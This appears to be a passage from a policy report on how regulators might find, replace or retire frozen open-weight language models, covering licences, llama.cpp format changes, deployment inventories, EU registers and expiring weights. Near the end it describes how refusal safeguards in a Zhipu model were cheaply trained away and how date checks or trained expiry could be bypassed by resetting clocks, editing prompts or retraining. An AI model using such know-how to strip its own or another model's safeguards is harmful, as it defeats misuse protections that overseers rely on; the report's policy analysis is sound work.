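A developer can set conditions in the licence for its weights. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China note that new licences for some Chinese models require certain large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. These terms affect future downloads much more than existing ones. IANS points out that a business can keep using a model it has already downloaded if the developer changes the terms for newer versions. Qwen3-32B's Apache 2.0 licence grants rights that the developer cannot revoke from a user who follows its conditions.

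A licence could require users to switch to a newer model. The 2022 licence for Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator, required users to make reasonable efforts to use the latest version. Many people still used early versions for years, and there is no well-known case of enforcement. A developer that tried to enforce such a clause would have a commercial interest in steering users to its own newest model, whether or not that model was verified.

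The people who maintain serving programs have a different kind of influence, because a frozen model needs a program to run it. In August 2023 the maintainers of llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary computers, changed its file format, and new versions stopped reading the old files. Users had to convert their files, download new ones or stay on the old program, but nobody had to change models. If maintainers dropped support for a model completely, this would mostly affect owners who install updates, and might encourage other owners to stay on insecure versions, like those that LeakIX found on about 1,000 servers.

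The end of support may also lead owners to replace models more often without making them more likely to choose verified ones. In the earlier worked example, the verified share reached 59 per cent after four and a half years when owners chose a verified model for 80 per cent of replacements. If they did so for only 20 per cent, the share would be about 20 per cent, and doubling the replacement rate would raise it only to 36 per cent. Unlike the end of support, a condition in a contract or regulation can specify the successor.

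### Finding the models

A government order can quickly remove a hosted model. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all its customers worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

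No single company could carry out such an order for an open-weight model. The regulator would have to find each owner, and may have few records to work from. Airbnb and DoorDash paid nothing to the Chinese developers whose models they used, so there were no invoices to trace. Owners can also rename a model, fine-tune it and build it into another product. Customers learned which model was inside Composer 2 only after an independent developer identified it. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) counts more than 100,000 models on Hugging Face derived from Alibaba's Qwen family alone.

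Internet scans can't find every deployment because they miss well-secured servers. SentinelLABS could not classify the networks of 16 to 19 per cent of the servers it found, depending on the method. It also warns that authorities often cannot tell who is responsible for a server they can see.

The most practical inventory is one each organisation keeps for itself. In 2011, US bank supervisors told banks to keep records of the models they used, mostly statistical models for credit and risk. A regulator could ask for a similar list of language models, with the fingerprint of each weights file and its installation date. DoorDash told investigators which model families it had deployed and spent more than $5,000 each on, so a large company can evidently produce such a list when it has to.

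The House chairmen's proposed "AI bill of materials" would help with models hidden inside products by telling buyers which models a product contains and where they came from. Sellers could still leave something out. Casper and colleagues call for better methods of tracing a model's origin, which an auditor could use to check a seller's declaration against the weights. These methods are more useful for checking a model somebody has already found than for finding it.

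Public registers have a narrower use. The AI Act sets up an EU database of high-risk systems, and public authorities must also register their own use of them. Registrants must describe a system's purpose and general workings but aren't specifically asked which model it uses. Systems exempt because of their age don't have to be registered, and those are the ones a regulator planning to replace models would most want to find.

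An order based on a register of deployments can only reach the models listed there. If the register lists half of all deployments and 90 per cent of their owners obey, 45 per cent of the models get replaced. The unlisted half would probably include the most neglected models, because an organisation that has forgotten it runs a model won't register it.

### Could weights expire?

If regulators can't find frozen models, developers could try to release weights that stop working on a set date. The simplest way is to have the serving program check the date. But the owner could set the computer's clock back or, since the weights are only numbers, run them with another program.

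A developer could instead train the model to refuse requests after a certain date. The model has no clock, so it would have to get the date from its prompt, which the owner controls. Further training could also remove the refusals. Bot Mutiny cites an estimate in the House report that it cost about $4,400 to cut the refusal rate of a new model by the Chinese company Zhipu from roughly 95 per cent to between 3 and 6 per cent. Those refusals were safeguards against misuse, but a trained expiry date would probably be about as easy to remove.

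Encryption would work better. The developer could distribute encrypted weights that only a secure chip can read, using a key that the owner has to renew every year. Most institutions would have no practical way around this. But the developer could then shut the model down by withholding the key, so the owner would lose the main benefit of self-hosting. Researchers could no longer inspect the weights freely, and a single leaked unencrypted copy would defeat the scheme. None of these methods affects models people have already downloaded.

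In the United States, a law requiring weights to expire might also face a constitutional challenge. It is unclear whether model weights count as speech, according to *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026). Rules about which models a bank may use for lending decisions would probably be easier to defend than rules about what a developer may publish.

Making permission to use a model expire is more realistic. The AI Act already does this on a small scale. When an outside body certifies a high-risk system, the certificate lasts at most four years for uses the Act lists as high-risk, and five for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Most of the listed uses don't need an outside certificate, so few frozen language models will face this deadline. But a financial regulator could also require approval for customer assistants to be renewed and, once verified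 models were affordable, renew it only for systems with a stated guarantee. The insurer would then know years in advance when it had to replace its old model.
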